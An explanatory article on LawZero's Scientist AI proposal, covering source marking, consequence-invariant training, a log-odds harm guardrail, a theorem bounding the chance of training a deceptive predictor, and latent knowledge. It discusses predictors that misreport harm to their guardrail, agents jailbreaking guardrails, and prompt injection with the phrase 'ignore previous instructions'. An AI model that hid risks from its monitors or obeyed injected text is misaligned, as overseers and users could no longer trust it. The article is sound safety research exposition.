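It is hard to ask an ordinary language model what is true. If someone types "Did the cousin leave her money?", the model predicts how a person would reply, and that person might be the con artist. The Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing, handles questions about what is true differently from questions about what someone would say. This is supposed to give users answers that no author in the data has chosen for them.

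### Marking who said what

The first stage rewrites the training data so that every record is true. The sentence "your cousin has left you money" may be false, but it is true that a letter with a certain date and return address contained it. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a *communication act*. They reserve another form, the *factual statement*, for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven results. Everything else goes in as a communication act, including theories in scientific papers.

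When the predictor explains why someone wrote X, it must also assign a probability to X being true. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, such as "the sender wants a fee", and the predictor assigns probabilities to those too. In the earlier example, the request for a fee raised the probability of fraud to 83 per cent, which leaves 17 per cent for a real legacy. If a second letter repeats the claim, and fraudsters and solicitors are equally likely to repeat themselves, the probability of a real legacy stays at 17 per cent. Suppose the probate registry then reports that it has no such will, which it would do in 95 per cent of fraudulent cases and 5 per cent of genuine ones. The probability of a real legacy falls to about 1 per cent. The registry's report is also a communication act, but it comes from a more reliable source.

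Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a predictor trained on marked sources would mainly learn about the people who make it.

Most verified facts concern mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements, and very few concern con artists. Bengio told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that these facts mainly serve to teach the network the form of a factual statement, so that people can later use that form to ask about psychology or politics. The design assumes that the form means the same thing in those subjects. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually explain the data more simply than claims do, because one fact can account for what many separate sources said. Their argument is convincing for the legacy,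 since the will, the bank records and the relatives would all have to fit. It is weaker where nearly everybody shares a mistake, because "X is true" and "everybody believes X" then explain much the same records.

The 2026 paper lists requirements for the marking but gives no algorithm that meets them. The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that existing language models could produce a rough first version by labeling who said what and collecting uncontroversial facts, and Bengio agreed. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. Errors biased in the same direction would matter more, and Bengio and colleagues do not rule out attacks on the marking process.

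### Training on a fixed record

In the second stage, developers train the predictor toward the posterior, given a broad prior and a fixed dataset. The training objective is zero only when every answer equals the posterior's. The training is meant to be consequence-invariant, so nothing that happens after the predictor gives an answer may affect the current run. Developers may not use reinforcement learning to reward a network for the results of its forecasts. They also may not choose between saved versions of it by how well they did in use, because that could favour one that had caused a bank run. If a newspaper prints a forecast that a bank will fail and the bank then fails, the failure can enter the dataset for a later run as an ordinary record.

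When a forecast can affect the event it predicts, the predictor answers a series of what-if questions, such as "if the newspaper announced 0.3, how probable would a failure be?" In the bank-run example, the answer is 0.1 for an announcement of 0.1 or 0.3, and 0.99 for an announcement of 0.99. Each question has one correct answer, so the predictor never has to choose between the two self-consistent forecasts, 0.1 and 0.99. A *scaffold*, ordinary code outside the network, makes that choice by written rules that people can audit. It might pick the forecast that leads to less harm, 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits to the least about the future, which here is also 0.1. They concede that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem.

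Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the forecast with roughly the smallest discrepancy when no self-consistent forecast exists. In the intensive care example, that forecast is 70 per cent, the same figure the accuracy-seeking predictor issued, and it leaves the patient without extra care. A scaffold that checked only for consistency would repeat the harm, even though no part of the system was pursuing a better score. Preventing that harm would require a separate check.

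### Three questions about one letter

Suppose the investigators have such a predictor and have already warned the teacher. They can ask it about the con artist, the legacy, and the effect of releasing the letter to whoever requested it.

| Question | Statement the predictor evaluates | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| What would the con artist write? | His next letter is letter A | 0.67 |
| Is the letter true? | The teacher's cousin left her money | 0.01 |
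| Would releasing the letter raise the chance of fraud? | Someone defrauds the teacher | 0.03 if released, 0.01 if withheld |

One network answers all three questions, and an honest predictor answers the first as accurately as the others, since it needs a good model of the con artist to explain his letters. A patient user could also recover next-word predictions from its answers, and so the full text of letter A. Bengio and colleagues present this as an advantage because it suggests that the design keeps all of a language model's abilities, but they haven't tested this. For the teacher, it means that a user could still get the letter even though the sources are marked, so something else has to prevent that.

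After a talk, an audience member asked whether a system that can predict agents already has the capability of agency. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, replied that this depends on the form of the query. Asking what somebody would say returns what a language model would return, whereas asking whether something is true needn't correspond to any action. People who ask what an agent would do to reach a goal face the usual dangers of agents, but at least they know they have asked for an agent.

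The factual form alone doesn't exclude such questions, because "the con artist's next letter will begin with 'Dear Margaret'" is a factual statement about the world. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose two rules for a public version. Users may ask only in the factual form, and they may not ask how agents would behave. Their example of a forbidden question is what, "factually", an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. A second copy of the system would screen the queries. The rule on agents would also forbid useful questions, such as whether the teacher will pay or whether a bank's customers will panic, and the investigators would need an exemption to ask their first question.

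Factual questions help more with the alignment paper. Researchers could propose a safety method and ask how likely it is to work, instead of asking what a future author would publish. An untrusted generator could even propose the method. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator judges them. A manipulative author then has less influence, because the answer is a probability instead of the author's text. But the data limit how informative that answer can be. If nothing in the record settles whether the method works, an honest predictor might answer 30 per cent, and the researchers would still have to decide what to do.

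### The guardrail's arithmetic

The third stage decides which answers to release. Let H be a harmful event that people have specified in ordinary language, such as "someone defrauds the teacher". The *guardrail* asks the predictor for the probability of H if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and withholds the answer when

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where p₁ is the probability with release, p₀ the probability without it, and α a threshold that people choose. Each logarithm is the log-odds of harm. For letter A they are −3.48 with release and −4.60 without, a rise of about 1.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail withholds the letter.

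The two probabilities depend on who is asking for the letter. If the investigators want it for their file, releasing it may leave the chance of fraud at 0.01, and the guardrail lets the same text through. A mistake about who the user is can therefore make the guardrail's estimate of harm wrong.

Measuring the rise in log-odds makes the rule stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. A threshold of 0.5 allows a rise from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. An answer that doubles a risk from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 adds 0.69, so it is withheld. The rule also assumes that saying nothing is the safe option, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but a hospital waiting for a forecast may not be safer without one.

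A guardrail should withhold more texts when its posterior gives more weight to a malicious author. Suppose a text leaves the chance of harm at 0.01 if its author is honest and raises it to 0.50 if the author is manipulative. If the posterior gives the manipulative author a weight of 1 per cent, the predicted chance of harm is about 0.015. The log-odds rise by 0.40, and the guardrail releases the text. With a weight of 5 per cent, the chance is 0.0345 and the log-odds rise by 1.26, so the guardrail withholds it. The guardrail starts withholding the text at a weight of about 1.3 per cent. In the alignment example the weight on a malign author reached 45 per cent, so a guardrail that linked such authors to harm would withhold the paper. This would protect the researchers but leave them without a solution. The protection also depends on that link, because a predictor that gave a malign author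 a high weight but couldn't foresee what the text would do might predict no extra harm.

An earlier proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), relies less on averages. Its rule multiplies the posterior weight of each possible theory of the world by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. With a weight of 5 per cent on the manipulative author, the products are 0.0095 for the honest theory and 0.025 for the manipulative one, so the guardrail uses a harm probability of 0.50 instead of the weighted average, 0.0345. The paper proves that, for independent observations from an unchanging source, the selected prediction is at least as high as the true theory's once there is enough data. The proof requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior probability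 above zero.

Many small releases can also add up to a large one. Extracting letter A word by word takes about 300 requests. If each released word raised the log-odds of fraud by only 0.01, every request would pass. But if these increases add up, they total 3, which raises the chance of fraud from 1 to about 17 per cent. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole series of releases. It suggests that a scaffold could keep a running risk budget, but leaves the design to later work.

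### The theorem and its two factors

The main theorem concerns the possibility that training could still produce a predictor that misreports harm to its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if its releases, after the guardrail filters them, raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with releasing nothing. This test uses the posterior's probabilities, so a predictor doesn't count as dangerous for missing a new kind of fraud that the data gave no hint of.

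They then sort all possible predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss. This gives an exact form of the bound C × R described earlier. R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band while the network's parameters are still random, and C_bad is the most by which training multiplies that share within any band, at any step:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

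The proof takes three lines. Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of the bands' shares after training, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, and an average can't exceed a limit that holds for every band.

For example, suppose one predictor per million is dangerous in a high-loss band, one per 100 million is dangerous in a low-loss band, and C_bad is 100. The bound is then 100 in a million. If training ends in the low-loss band 90 per cent of the time, the probability is at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about 11 in a million.

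So the result depends almost entirely on its premises. Even a training process that always produced a dangerous predictor would satisfy the theorem, with C_bad equal to 1 / R_shell and a bound of one. The authors acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once one assumes a limit on C_bad, and that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

They again argue that R_shell is small because coordinated errors are rare. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small only because the errors are assumed to be independent, as in the example of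 the theft that needed 20 wrong reports. A network that understated risk whenever doing so served some goal would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one network in a million at a given loss contained such a mechanism, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

The rarity of dangerous predictors at the start of training is also weak evidence that they will be rare at the end. In his 2025 talk, Bengio calculated that random play would find a winning line in Go with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, assuming that one move in 100 is good and that a win takes 100 good moves. Yet programs that start from random parameters learn to win at Go, because their training rewards winning, which makes the equivalent of C_bad enormous. The argument for the Scientist AI is that its training has no comparable reward for harm. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they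 share some feature that it favours for other reasons.

An appendix to the 2026 paper estimates the dangerous share of a band more closely, as at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

Here K measures the accidental help from training, and K_μ measures any bias in the random starting networks. N counts the patterns of error that would cause the harm, and dΨ measures how rare each pattern is. If dΨ were 50 and the other terms came to 20, the share would be at most e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion. If the other terms also came to 50, the bound would be one, which excludes nothing. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to easily exceed the other terms because d grows with the number of possible queries. They concede that dΨ can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary with little increase in loss. A single mechanism that acts only on a few safety questions might be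 such a case.

The safety argument also assumes, as mentioned earlier, that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. If it weren't, perfect training would produce a dangerous predictor. Readers who doubt the limit on C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result in another appendix. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior and so inherits its safety, but this result gives no assurance about the intermediate networks during training.

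### A boundary that other people have to keep

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper excludes misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the predictor, and the theorem doesn't cover multiple interacting predictors.

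It doesn't cover prompt injection either, in which a web page or email contains text such as "ignore previous instructions". The authors expect marking sources to help, because the predictor would receive the words as something somebody wrote instead of as an instruction. They leave a proper analysis to future work.

These exclusions invite the objection that the guarantee doesn't cover programs built around the predictor. A short program could query the predictor for the probability that the teacher pays after each letter, receive 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and send letter A. The predictor would still be outcome-insensitive, but the combination would be the payment-seeking machine. Outcome-insensitivity therefore secures safety only while somebody keeps the guardrail on and the wrong programs out, and no fact about the network can ensure that.

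Fornasiere and colleagues largely agree, and say that people will have to restrict and regulate access. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and that technical safety is not sufficient without international agreements. The researchers reply that agency would at least be in code that people can read, instead of in parameters that they can't. This helps developers who want to avoid harm and might otherwise build in a goal without knowing it, but it does nothing to stop a fraudster who writes the short program on purpose.

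As the next stage of the work, Bengio wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. An agent trained by someone else might search for inputs on which the guardrail errs, as people do when they jailbreak chatbots. He called a completely adversarial contest of this sort hopeless for any imperfect guardrail. He plans to use one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm, and to train it so that its choices don't exploit unreliable estimates. The 2026 theorem doesn't extend to that system.

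### What the network may know without reporting it

Even an unmodified predictor might represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. It arises because people can train a network only on answers they can supply, so the network may learn to report what people would say. Suppose the predictor has worked out from postmarks that the con artist has an accomplice at the bank, but no investigator has noticed. If the investigators ask whether there is an accomplice, the predictor may give the answer they would have reached themselves.

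The design addresses part of this by describing hidden causes in the same language as observed records. For example, the Explainer can propose the statement "The con artist has an accomplice". The predictor must then give it a probability, and training penalises that probability if it doesn't fit the rest of the explanation. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't express as statements. The hidden malicious process discussed earlier also remains a worry. Their answer to it relies on the theorem, so it is only as strong as the case that C_bad and R_shell are small.

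In his talk, Bengio relied on the claim that, with enough data and computation, the predictor might fail to report something it could deduce but would not confidently assert something false. For uncertain events, one can ask about the probability itself, since a statement like "the posterior probability of fraud is below 0.016" is either true or false given the data. Bengio considers this sufficient for safety, because people can refuse to act whenever the predictor is unsure about harm.

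The guardrail rule in the 2026 paper doesn't do this automatically. It compares two probabilities, so if a predictor had no information about the danger and answered 0.5 both with and without release, the rise would be zero and the rule would allow the text's release. The scaffold also needs to check how reliable the two estimates are. Bengio and colleagues call for safety margins and for withholding answers when the error may be large. If the predictor puts the risk after release at 0.014 but could be off by 0.005, the true posterior might be 0.019, above the limit of 0.016 for a starting risk of 0.01.

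When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the hidden statements might drift. "It is true that" might come to mean something like "a well-informed person would accept that". The two agree on most questions that people can check, so the drift would be hard to notice. He thought researchers could test for it by comparing the statements' meaning with how an ordinary language model interprets them. This would catch large changes, but an ordinary model learns what "true" means from human writing, which is where the confusion between the two meanings starts.

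### Putting the premises to the test

The 2026 paper proposes tests of its premises but reports no results. To check the marking, researchers could ask matched questions in the two forms, such as "the cousin left her money" and "a letter said that the cousin left her money", and see whether the answers stay distinct through paraphrase and translation. To check R_shell, they could train many networks from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that finds none would not confirm it, because it could have missed networks that are rare or well hidden.

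Bengio described two further experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch on the marked data and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same material. In the other, it would continue training a larger pre-trained model with the new objective and measure whether deception falls as training goes on. The second costs less for a given level of ability, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires starting from random weights. Also, most open models that the team tried lost benchmark points after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them to the benchmarks. A drop in scores therefore can't show whether the new objective has made the model less capable.
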